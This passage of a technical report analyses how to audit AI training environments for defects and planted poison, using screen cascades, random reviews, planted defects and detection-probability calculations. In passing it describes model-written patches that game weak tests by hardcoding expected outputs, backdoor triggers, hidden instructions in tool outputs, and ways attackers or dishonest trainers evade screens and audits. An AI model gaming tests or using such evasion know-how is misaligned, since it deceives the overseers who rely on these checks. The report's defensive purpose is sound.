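| Execution check | Under $0.01 to $0.09, from Rajan | Wrong patches that pass | Insecure patches that pass, if the reference is sound |
| Model reads a 500,000-token rollout | $1.50, estimated | Reward hacking visible in the record | Leaked data or disabled security checks, if they occur in that rollout |

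Asking a model directly about security is not enough. Rajan cites an experiment by Trad and colleagues in which a model judge identified malicious patches on SWE-bench Verified with 55.4% accuracy. If half the patches were malicious, guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Triggers are the hardest problem to catch, because every screen that runs the environment normally may miss them. A judge that reads rollouts can catch a trigger only if a rollout contains both the trigger and the behaviour it causes. OpenAI's investigators look for data theft and unauthorised access, so they might notice a leak like the one in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, but they might not connect it with the phrase that caused it.

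A search across the whole training set could look for the trigger itself. Reflection already compares tasks to remove near-duplicates. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of seven characters and treats two training tasks as duplicates if they share at least 95% of the distinct runs found in either. That threshold would catch a poisoned task copied many times with tiny changes, but it would miss a short phrase repeated in 200 otherwise different tasks, because the phrase makes up so little of each text. Searching for rare phrases that recur in unrelated tasks would work better and cost little, although it would also turn up many harmless phrases.

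An author who knows how a screen works can design an environment to pass it. In *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, task authors run the automated checks on every revision, which helps honest authors fix mistakes before a reviewer sees them. A developer that buys environments from suppliers could likewise let them run its checks for defects, but keep its checks for tampering private.

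## Measuring what a screen misses

After choosing its screens, a developer still has to measure how often they clear environments they should have flagged. This requires checking some of the cleared environments, because expert review of the flagged ones reveals only which flags were false alarms. Experts could confirm 90% of the flags and still not know whether the screen had caught nearly all the bad environments or only a few.

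### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn the true condition of patients with normal scans. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

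Someone who counts only the patients with biopsies would conclude that the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But that count includes three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the normal ones (400 × 5/40):

corrected sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

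This correction, devised by Begg and Greenes, requires that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If so, the share of patients with each scan result who have the disease is unbiased, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. In an audit, the share of flags that experts confirm is therefore reliable for flagged environments. The share of bad environments among the cleared ones is also reliable if experts choose which of those to review at random, but it will be biased if they choose ones that look odd for some other reason.

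Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit has the same gap. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents that could run tests and inspect the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement from their summaries. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

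If all 249 are among the 286, the engineers confirmed 87% of the filter's flags. OpenAI reports no expert review of the other 445 tasks, so the filter's sensitivity is unknown. The table shows how sensitivity depends on the share of those 445 that are broken.

| Broken share of the 445 cleared tasks (assumed) | Broken tasks missed | Filter's sensitivity | Broken share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
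| 0% | 0 | 100% | 34% |
| 5% | 22 | 92% | 37% |
| 20% | 89 | 74% | 46% |
| 40% | 178 | 58% | 58% |

The published results are compatible with every row. The top row is unlikely, partly because the filter relied on traces of failed attempts, and a task with loose tests may produce few failures because wrong solutions pass. The engineers judged loose tests to be the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so automated checks seem to have understated this defect even among the flagged tasks.

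The figures are not fully consistent. OpenAI reports 286 flagged tasks but also writes that its pipeline flagged 200 broken tasks, which is probably the number left after the agents' review. It also writes that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If that claim covers all 286 tasks, it is unclear why the engineers counted only 249 as broken, so it may apply only to the 200.

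### A final pass over the whole set

Dan and colleagues audited the same 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, but they finished by reviewing the whole set, which gives some indication of what their screens had missed. They first repaired 40 container images. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, found 326 clean and failed to run on 18. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and re-audited each batch until about 700 of the 731 passed.

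Two further model-based audits nevertheless flagged 200 of these tasks. One compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, without running code, and flagged 161. The other examined attempts by four agent set-ups for failures caused by the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had not. When engineers revise tasks until they pass an audit, they remove the flaws that the audit can detect, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that the tasks have no other flaws.

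By release, Dan and colleagues had repaired 68 of the 200 flagged tasks, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. Their final review changed 340 tasks, only 17 of which were among the 200. The next table separates the repairs and discards that began with a flag from the repairs made in the final review. It omits 21 miscellaneous cases.

| Main defect | Repaired after a confirmed flag | Discarded | Repaired in the final review | Share found through flags |
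|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction leaks the solution | 18 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 8 | 5 | 2 | 87% |
| Tests require something unstated | 25 | 22 | 94 | 33% |
| Tests too weak | 0 | 33 | 1 | 97% |
| Verifier or environment defect | 0 | 19 | 228 | 8% |

Engineers repaired 25 tasks for unstated requirements because of confirmed flags and 94 because of the final review. They also discarded 22 flagged tasks with unstated requirements, so the screens led them to 47 of the 141 tasks with this defect, or 33%. The screens may have flagged up to 17 of the 94 for another reason, and counting those would raise the share to at most 45%.

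These shares may understate the screens' sensitivity. Most of the repairs for unstated requirements are short additions, such as an exact value or string that the tests check, and a cautious reviewer might add one even if few correct solutions would have failed without it. The published accounting also lists every repair under a later flag or the final review, although engineers had already revised the 387 tasks from the earlier audit. Some of the 94 could be earlier revisions that the final review kept, so the later screens would have had nothing left to find in those tasks.

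The share found through flags varies widely between types of defect. The screens performed worst on verifier and environment defects, most of which were in grading files that neither audit examined closely. The overall average of 29% would not apply to another set with a different mix of defects.

The 97% for weak tests is almost certainly too high. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 released tasks, sampled by repository. The model made one attempt at each task without seeing the tests and another after reading them. In 23 tasks, the verifier accepted a patch that failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

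In 35 more tasks, a patch passed but the checks could not settle whether it was correct. Models judged which patches were wrong, without any human labels. Rajan treats the count of 23 as a lower bound, because a stronger attacker or better checks might find more.

If the rate of 23% holds across all 642 tasks, about 148 of them still have tests that accept a wrong patch. Adding these to the 34 tasks in the weak-tests row would reduce the share found through flags from 97% to about 18%. The two definitions of a weak test are not identical, so the 18% is approximate. The final review missed these tasks as well, partly because the engineers had a policy of not writing new tests. Checking a screen against a complete expert review therefore overstates its sensitivity when the experts and the screen miss the same things.

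### Defects that survived review in Terminal-Bench

People and models had also checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release. Version 2.1, announced in May 2026, fixes 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the 28 to three sources, with some overlap: an audit by the AI developer Z.ai (11 tasks), public issue reports and proposed fixes (5 tasks), and their own audit (14 tasks).

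The original reviewers could not have caught all of these. Buchanan and colleagues class 12 as involving drift, where a software package or web page changed after the release. In 16 tasks the instruction did not match the tests, which someone could usually have noticed at the start. For example, one verifier checked that a database file was unchanged, byte for byte, but the instruction did not include this requirement.

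Buchanan and colleagues then compared their model-based screen with the list of repaired tasks. Its precision was 57.1% and its sensitivity 71.4%, which corresponds to 35 flagged tasks, including 20 of the 28 repaired ones. They caution that the screen helped produce the list, so the comparison measures agreement with the repairs more than independent detection. Defects that everyone overlooked would not lower the sensitivity. Rajan found such defects by replaying 142 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. A model review classified four attempts, on two tasks, as wrong, and version 2.1 of the benchmark had fixed neither problem. One of the four was a random sampling program that gave wrong results for skewed distributions, but the verifier tested it only on the standard normal distribution.

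A better test of the same screen used 34 tasks drawn at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from many benchmarks. People reviewed all 34, including those the screen hadn't flagged. The screen flagged 14, and the reviewers confirmed 12. Buchanan and colleagues describe three defective tasks that the screen missed: one had an incorrect reference answer, one had a grader that gave inconsistent scores, and one had a question with two plausible answers. If those are the only misses, the screen caught 12 of 15 defective tasks, a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%.

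Having experts review every environment in a random subset avoids verification bias and works well for common defects, but it is much less useful for rare poison. If 20 of 10,000 environments are poisoned, a random sample of 34 will usually contain none, so the experts will learn nothing about how often the screen catches poison.

### Random reviews of cleared environments

An auditor can save expert time by drawing the random sample only from the cleared environments, since experts already review the flagged ones. Suppose the screen flags 500 of 10,000 environments and clears 9,500. Experts review 200 of the cleared environments, chosen at random, and find no poison. If a share p of the cleared environments is poisoned and reviewers recognise every case, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

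(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

Up to 1.5% of the cleared environments, or about 140 of the 9,500, could therefore still be poisoned. A simpler version of the calculation is 3/n, where n is the number of reviews. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. They wanted to remind surgeons that a complication they haven't yet had in their operations can still happen.

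The limit is higher if reviewers miss some poison, because a clean sample rules out only the poison they would have recognised. Dividing the limit by the reviewers' sensitivity, h, adjusts for this. The adjusted limit is about 1.9%, or 180 environments, at h = 0.8 and about 3%, or 280 environments, at h = 0.5.

A clean sample of 200 is therefore good evidence against a large attack but poor evidence against a small one. At h = 0.8, it is just enough to rule out 200 poisoned environments, about as many as Guo and colleagues used in their backdoor experiment. But if the screen had cleared 20 poisoned environments, even perfect reviewers would have a 65% chance of finding none in the sample. To rule out 20 with 95% confidence, they would need about 1,320 clean reviews, or about 7,900 hours at the middle estimate of six hours per poison review.

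Ordinary defects are easier to estimate because they are common. If 20 of the 200 sampled environments had weak tests, the estimate for all cleared environments would be 10%, or 950, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 620 to 1,420. That range is precise enough to decide whether to improve the screen.

Estimating the screen's sensitivity from this result is harder. Suppose experts confirmed 10 poisoned environments among the 500 flagged ones. If the sample of 200 contains no poisoned environments, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If it contains one, scaling up gives about 48 misses among the 9,500 unflagged environments, and the estimate falls to 17%. Even a clean sample doesn't rule out 140 misses, which would put the sensitivity at 7%.

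Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening. In their example of 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if one cancer, rather than two, is found after a normal scan. They also discuss a published study of a human papillomavirus test that had no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculate that a single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%. An auditor who finds little or no poison should therefore report the upper limit on what remains and treat any estimate of sensitivity as very uncertain.

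Lawyers use the same procedure when software or keywords select which documents a company must hand over to its opponent. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that approved an "elusion test", in which people review a random sample of the documents that the search left out. In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, reported by FindLaw, reviewers read 2,397 of 590,706 such documents and found two that the search should have caught. That rate suggests the search missed about 490 documents in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. A few hundred missed documents may matter little to a lawsuit, but an attacker could need fewer poisoned environments than that.

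### Planted defects

An auditor can estimate the screen's sensitivity directly by planting known defects, without waiting for real ones to turn up. The auditor alters copies of sound environments, runs them to confirm that the alterations work, and mixes them with the other environments before the screen runs. If the screen flags 35 of 50 altered copies, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 81%.

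The plants can also be used to test the experts. Suppose the 35 flagged plants go into the ordinary review queue and experts recognise 28 of them. The estimate of h is then 80%, with an interval of about 64% to 90%. This measured value would be a better basis for a budget than the 0.8 assumed in the earlier examples. The cascade as a whole has caught 28 of the 50 plants, or 56%.

These estimates apply only to the kinds of defect the auditor planted. As with reviewer sensitivity, an average across kinds can hide a complete failure on one of them. With ten plants for each of five tampering techniques, the screen could catch every example of three techniques, half of the fourth and none of the fifth, and still score 70%. Ten plants can be enough to expose a serious weakness, because ten misses out of ten put the 95% upper limit on the screen's sensitivity to that technique at 26%. They are too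 few to show that the screen is good at catching a technique, because ten catches out of ten would still be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74%.

An auditor could use published attacks as templates, planting versions of the certificate tasks from Roesner and Kohno's experiment, hidden instructions in tool outputs like those that Boisvert and colleagues used, and triggers spread across many tasks. Tasks that share a trigger have to be planted as a group, because the repetition may be the only thing a screen can detect. Fifty such tasks are therefore closer to one test of the screen than to fifty.

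The planted attacks should come from someone who did not build the screen. The screen's builders will tend to plant attacks they already thought of, which makes its sensitivity look too high. Clumsy alterations can also inflate the estimate. For example, an edited file may stand out because it has a recent date, which a careful attacker would avoid.

Planted poison also has to stay out of training. The auditor needs a list of every altered copy, held separately from the review team, and software that checks the final training set against that list. A plant left in by mistake could cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent.

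### Overlap between two screens

If two screens check the same environments, the overlap between the defects they find gives another estimate of how many defects exist. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking and releasing the animals in one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 audits, the comparison of documents flagged 161 tasks and the study of failed attempts flagged 54. Since 39 of the 54 were new, both audits had flagged the other 15. The comparison had thus found 15/54, or 28%, of the tasks in the second group. If it found the same share of all defective tasks, the total would be:

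161 × 54 / 15 ≈ 580

This would mean that about four-fifths of the 731 tasks were defective and that the two audits together had missed 380. Several problems make the estimate unsafe:

- The small overlap makes it very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the 28% runs from about 18% to 41%, so the total could be anywhere from about 390 to more tasks than the benchmark contains.
- It counts flags, and some were wrong. Dan and colleagues report that engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks.
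- The audits looked for partly different defects. An instruction that gives away the solution rarely makes a model fail, so the second audit would seldom flag it. This reduces the overlap and makes the total too high.
- Some defects are easier than others for any model to notice. If both audits find mostly those, the overlap grows and the total comes out too low.

The project eventually repaired or discarded 480 tasks. This total is probably similar to an estimate of 580 only by coincidence, because more than half of the 480 tasks had verifier or environment defects, which neither audit was good at finding.

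Shared blind spots are the greater danger when searching for poisoned environments. Suppose 20 environments are poisoned, and two screens both catch the same 10 obvious ones. The formula estimates a total of 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which suggests that the screens missed nothing, when in fact they missed 10. Buchanan and colleagues found that pairs of cheaper models agreed on whether to flag a task in 69 to 79 of 89 cases. Two stronger coding agents agreed on the defect category with a kappa of 0.80. Such agreement could mean that both models are right or that both overlook the same defects, and the overlap doesn't show which.

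The formula also fails when the screens have no finds in common, because it divides by zero, and this is likely when poison is rare. The overlap is more useful as a warning. If two good screens each keep turning up confirmed defects that the other missed, many more probably remain, but a large overlap doesn't prove that few remain.

### Keeping the screen's verdict away from reviewers

All these estimates depend on expert verdicts, which the screen can influence. A reviewer who reads the screen's report first may look for reasons to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. If the report names a loose test, the reviewer may confirm that problem and never inspect an altered package that makes the environment dangerous. A reviewer who knows that the screen cleared an environment may search it less thoroughly, which makes the screen look better than it is.

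The effect on a random sample could be large. Suppose experts recognise 80% of poison in a normal review but only 40% when they believe the environment is clean. If they find none in 200 reviews, the upper limit is about 3.7%, or 350 of the 9,500 cleared environments. That is about twice the 1.9% that the auditor would calculate from h = 0.8.

OpenAI had its engineers form a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they used the pipeline's analysis. They assigned their final labels afterwards, so the analysis could still have changed their minds. They marked more tasks as broken than the agents did, which suggests they weren't simply copying the agents' verdicts. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and if they knew this, they may have expected to find something wrong.

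The engineers who worked for Dan and colleagues had specific claims to check. They were willing to reject them, and 26 of the 45 tasks whose flags they rejected had been flagged for a supposed solution leak. But their verdicts don't measure how well they would do without a claim to check, as in a random review of cleared environments.

An auditor can reduce both effects by putting flagged environments, random cleared ones and plants into a single queue without labels. The expert records a verdict before seeing the screen's report, if there is one, and may then add a second verdict. The difference between the two shows how much the report changed the expert's judgment, and the auditor uses the first to estimate what the screen missed.

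## Detection probability when a screen chooses what experts see

In a random audit, every environment has the same chance of reaching an expert. In a cascade, that chance depends on the screen's result, so the detection probability depends on the screen's sensitivity as well as the number of reviews.

### The ceiling set by the screen

Suppose experts review each flagged environment once and review no others. A poisoned environment reaches them only if the screen flags it, which happens with probability s. An expert then recognises the poison with probability h, so the audit catches the environment with probability s × h. With s = 0.7 and h = 0.8, that is 56%.

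Once experts have reviewed every flagged environment, more hours can help only if experts use them to repeat reviews. If reviewers' errors were independent, a second review of every flagged environment would raise their combined sensitivity from 80% to 96% and the catch probability to 67%. Further reviews could not raise the catch probability above 70%, because the screen cleared the other 30% of poisoned environments, so experts never see them.

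The ceiling matters most when few environments are poisoned. If the audit has at most a 56% chance of catching each poisoned environment, independently of the others, its chance of detecting an attack is at most 56% with one poisoned environment, 81% with two and 98% with five.

Medical testing has the same ceiling. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modelled a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 70% of infections, followed by a laboratory test that detects 90%. If only people with a positive rapid test get the laboratory test, the two together detect 63%. In a population of 100,000 with 50 infections, this takes 3,034 laboratory tests and finds about 32 of the 50. Giving everyone the laboratory test would find 45 but take 100,000 tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of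 diagnostic tests* that improving the second test doesn't help people the first one missed.

### More tiers, and errors that overlap

If an environment must pass several tiers to reach an expert, and the tiers and experts make errors independently, the probability of detecting a poisoned environment is the product of their sensitivities. Suppose one model flags 90% of poisoned environments, a second model passes on 80% of those, and experts recognise 80% of what they receive. The cascade catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. Another tier with a sensitivity of 80% would reduce this to 46%. Each tier saves expert hours by removing false alarms, but it also removes some poisoned environments.

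In practice, a screen and an expert may find the same poison easy or difficult. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, accounts for this by adding a covariance to the product:

catch probability = s × h + covariance

The covariance is positive if experts are better at recognising the poison the screen flags than the poison it clears. With s = 0.7 and h = 0.8, if experts recognise all the poison the screen flags, the covariance reaches its maximum of 0.14 and the catch probability rises from 56% to 70%. If all the poison that experts would miss is in flagged environments, the covariance is at its minimum of −0.06 and the catch probability is 50%.

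Positive covariance therefore helps experts detect poisoned environments in the flagged queue, but it makes random reviews of cleared environments less effective. In the 70% case, the screen clears 30% of the poisoned environments, and expert sensitivity in a random review of cleared environments would be about 33%, compared with an average of 80% over all poisoned environments.

Fanshawe and colleagues found overlapping errors in repeated tests for bowel cancer. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. A second, equally sensitive test with independent errors would be expected to raise combined detection to 99%. The second test missed the same cancer as the first, so combined detection stayed at 90%. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that assuming independence can overstate detection.

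The same applies to two model-based screens when the audit flags an environment if either model objects. If each catches 70% of poisoned environments and their errors are independent, together they catch 91%. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a strong correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to choose the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the chance that both screens miss a poisoned environment is:

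0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21

Together they would catch about 79%, only 9 percentage points more than one screen alone.

Choosing models from different developers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier models from different providers shared errors about as often as three models from Google's Gemini family.

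Adding a weaker model as a second screen could sometimes help more than adding another strong one. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. If that held for poison, adding a weak screen with 50% sensitivity would raise the combined sensitivity from 70% to about 83%. The weak screen would probably also produce more false alarms. All these correlations come from comparing answers, and there appear to be no equivalent measurements for poisoned environments.

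Overlapping errors also limit cascades that send only uncertain cases to a second model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, an inexpensive classifier that marks text against a rubric and reports its confidence. On Jev's most confident errors, language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Cascades that began with Jev and then used inexpensive language models mainly saved money. They beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers.

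A second tier is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first, which is an advantage of using execution checks rather than a second model.

### Adding random reviews of cleared environments

Experts can catch poison that the screen missed if they spend part of their time on cleared environments drawn at random. Let f be the share of flagged environments that they review, and r the share of cleared ones. If h is the same in both groups, the chance of catching any given poisoned environment is:

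catch probability = s × f × h + (1 − s) × r × h

The first term covers poisoned environments that the screen flags, and the second covers those it clears.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 environments, 20 of them poisoned, with time for 600 reviews. Suppose the screen has a sensitivity of 0.7 and wrongly flags 5% of the clean environments. It flags 499 clean environments and, on average, 14 poisoned ones, for a total of 513. Experts review 400 of these, chosen at random, and 200 of the 9,487 cleared environments:

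0.7 × (400/513) × 0.8 + 0.3 × (200/9,487) × 0.8 ≈ 0.437 + 0.005 = 0.442

The probability of catching at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.442)^20, which is more than 99.9%. Using all 600 reviews on a uniform random sample instead gives a probability of about 63%.

The random reviews add almost nothing to this result, but only they can catch a poisoned environment if the attacker makes all 20 look ordinary to the screen. The 400 reviews of flagged environments then catch none of the 20, and each poisoned environment has a 200/9,501 chance of a random review. At h = 0.8, the audit catches each with a probability of about 1.7%, and the chance of catching at least one is 29%.

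| Audit | Detection probability, 20 poisoned | Detection probability, 1 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 uniform random reviews | 63% | 5% |
| 400 flagged and 200 random, s = 0.7 | More than 99.9% | 45% |
| 400 flagged and 200 random, all poison evades the screen | 29% | 2% |
| Flagged environments only, all poison evades the screen | 0% | 0% |

If only one environment is poisoned, the audit is more likely to miss it than find it, even when the screen works as expected. The screened audit is still about nine times as likely to find it as uniform sampling with the same number of reviews.

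A screen doesn't need to be very good to justify this use of expert time. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and the same split of reviews, a sensitivity of 20% is enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 poisoned environments. At 5% sensitivity, the cascade is only as good as uniform sampling, because the screen flags poisoned environments exactly as often as clean ones. Below 5%, the cascade is worse than uniform sampling.

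The result of more than 99.9% assumes that the screen has a 70% chance of flagging each poisoned environment, independently of the others. That assumption could be badly wrong if the attacker uses one technique throughout. Suppose the screen always flags seven out of ten techniques and never flags the other three, and the attacker picks one of the ten at random. The detection probability is then about 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 29%, or 79%.

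If the experts also never recognise one technique in five, as in the earlier example, and the techniques they miss are unrelated to those the screen misses, the cascade's detection probability falls to about 64%, compared with 57% for uniform sampling. Most of the cascade's apparent advantage therefore came from treating each environment as an independent chance to catch the attacker.

### What each guarantee depends on

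Uniform sampling gives every environment the same 6% chance of review in this example, and an attacker can't lower that chance by making the poison look harmless. The audit can still fail if experts don't recognise the poison when they see it.

The cascade's 99.9% detection probability depends on how likely this screen is to flag the poison. An auditor can estimate that only from other items, such as planted defects or earlier attacks. In the earlier example with 50 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity had a lower bound of 56%. Even at that sensitivity, the detection probability here would exceed 99.9%. Planting more of the same defects would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show whether a new attack resembles them.

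Random reviews of cleared environments preserve part of the guarantee that uniform sampling provides. Each cleared environment has a 2.1% chance of review, about a third of its chance under uniform sampling, so the worst-case detection probability is 29% rather than zero. Compared with uniform sampling, the auditor is less likely to catch an attack that evades the screen but much more likely to catch one that doesn't.

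Other audits use the same safeguard. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that checks labels in 300 groups, giving priority to groups where checks seem most informative. When choosing the next group, the method gives 40% of the weight to group size alone, so every group with items left keeps a positive chance of selection. The method's statistical guarantee requires this.

A related method is designed to guarantee the sensitivity itself. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, studied searches in which a cheap model scores every record and an expensive check, such as human review, can cover only a few. One application was finding hummingbirds in months of video, where fewer than 0.1% of frames contained one. When the target was to find 90% of the relevant records, NoScope, an earlier system, met it in only about half of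 the runs. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) explains that simply taking whatever score cutoff fits a labelled sample doesn't produce a valid confidence interval.

Kang and colleagues' method uses the labelled sample to set a lower cutoff that allows for sampling error. It selects high-scoring records for labelling more often, but also picks some records uniformly at random in case the scores are misleading or adversarial. An auditor could use the method to decide how many environments to flag, provided the experts' labels are reliable.

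With 20 poisoned environments among 10,000, however, a uniform sample of 200 contains on average only 0.4 poisoned environments. The auditor would have little evidence for choosing a cutoff, and might be able to guarantee high sensitivity only by sending nearly everything to experts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that returning the whole dataset always meets such a target but saves no work.

The auditor also has to freeze the training set before randomly drawing any environments for review. Otherwise, a supplier who learns the selection could replace a poisoned environment before its review, or alter one after experts have passed it.

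### An experiment with ranked training steps

The closest experiment on how a screen's ranking affects an audit is in *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). In its setting, a client pays another company to fine-tune a language model and wants to know whether the company followed the agreed procedure. The company might skip updates to the model or use a different learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Repeating the whole run would reveal either change but would cost as much as the original training.

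In this system, the company records every training step and saves the full state of the run at regular checkpoints. It seals these records cryptographically before the auditor randomly selects steps to check. To check a step, the auditor reloads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training from there and checks whether the results match exactly. This replay corresponds to expert review, and the reported training data correspond to the screen.

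The auditor scores each step by how unusual it looks and ranks the steps by score. The score adds the distances of the training loss change and the model update size from their medians, each relative to its typical spread. The top 15% of steps form a suspicious group, which receives about 80% of the checks. The auditor draws the remaining checks from all steps not already selected.

Xia and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance of selecting at least one altered step:

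P = 1 − [C(H − k_H, n_H) / C(H, n_H)] × [C(N − n_H − k, n_R) / C(N − n_H, n_R)]

N is the number of steps, k the number of altered steps, H the size of the suspicious group and k_H the number of altered steps in it. The auditor makes n_H checks in that group and n_R afterwards. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first fraction is the chance that the n_H checks miss every altered step, and the second is the chance that the n_R checks also miss.

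In one case, the run had 100 steps, five of them altered, and two of the five were in the suspicious group of 15. With 12 checks, the auditor spends 10 on the suspicious group and 2 elsewhere:

P = 1 − [C(13, 10) / C(15, 10)] × [C(85, 2) / C(90, 2)] ≈ 1 − 0.095 × 0.891 ≈ 92%

If the suspicious group had contained none of the five, the first fraction would be 1 and the detection probability would be only 11%, compared with 48% for twelve uniform checks. The ranking can therefore make twelve checks much more or much less effective than uniform sampling.

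Xia and colleagues then calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step and measured how long audits of that size took.

| Alteration | Altered steps in the suspicious group | Checks, uniform | Checks, ranked | Median time, uniform | Median time, ranked | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
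| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

In the first row, the ranking cut the number of checks by 68% but the time by only 49%. Checking one step can mean repeating several earlier ones, and the audit has a fixed start-up time. Expert reviews could show a similar effect if random sampling selected more environments that share packages, because one dependency check would then cover several of them.

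The ranking was also unreliable across runs. In 200-step runs of a larger model, the suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with a changed learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. An auditor who had tested the ranking only on changed learning rates would have overestimated how well it finds skipped updates.

A dishonest company could make the problem worse by reporting smooth, ordinary-looking values before the records are sealed, since sealing only prevents later changes. When Xia and colleagues replaced the values at the altered steps with smoothed ones, none of those steps remained in the suspicious group. The ranked audit then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues calculated these figures using known altered steps and did not test the audit against an attacker who adapted to it.

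A small audit can also end up with no random checks. The rule rounds up the suspicious group's share of the checks, so if there are four or fewer, they all go to that group. An auditor who wants a minimum level of protection has to set aside some checks for random selection.

The percentages don't carry over to environments. Fine-tuning steps are much easier to check than environments, because exact replay can show that a step differs from its record, while an expert has to judge whether an environment is poisoned. Xia and colleagues also used the known altered steps to set the number of checks, which a real auditor could not do. They based the savings on audit times from a single honest run of 100 steps.

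The system also doesn't check the agreed training data for poison. If a company faithfully trained on a poisoned environment, every step would match its record and the company would pass the audit. The experiment supports the narrower point that a ranking saves work only when it captures the alteration the auditor needs to find.

### Finding one poisoned environment or all of them

An audit can be almost certain to find at least one poisoned environment and still leave most of them in the training set. In the example with s = 0.7, the cascade catches each of the 20 poisoned environments with a probability of 44%, so on average it finds about 9 and leaves about 11.

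If catches are independent, the chance of finding all k poisoned environments is the catch probability raised to the power k. The next table compares the two goals for the same 20 poisoned environments.

| Audit | Chance of finding at least one | Average number left | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 uniform random reviews | 63% | 19.0 | Practically zero |
| 400 flagged and 200 random, s = 0.7 | More than 99.9% | 11.2 | About 1 in 12 million |
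| All 513 flagged, no random reviews, s = 0.7 | More than 99.9% | 8.8 | About 1 in 110,000 |
| All 10,000 environments | More than 99.9% | 4.0 | 1.2% |

Even if experts review every environment, they will usually miss some of the 20 poisoned ones, because each review has a 20% chance of missing the poison. For a 95% chance of finding all 20, the audit would have to catch each one with a probability of about 99.7%. Without random reviews, that probability can't exceed the screen's sensitivity, s, so s would have to be at least 99.7%.

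When an attacker poisons more environments, experts are more likely to find at least one but less likely to find them all. Suppose an attacker poisons 200, approximately the number in Guo and colleagues' backdoor experiment. The screen would flag about 630 environments, and experts would have time to review only 400 of them. On average, they would find about 72 poisoned environments and leave about 128. Nobody knows whether 128 would be enough for the attack to work on a different model and training set, so removing the 72 would not make the remaining environments safe to use.

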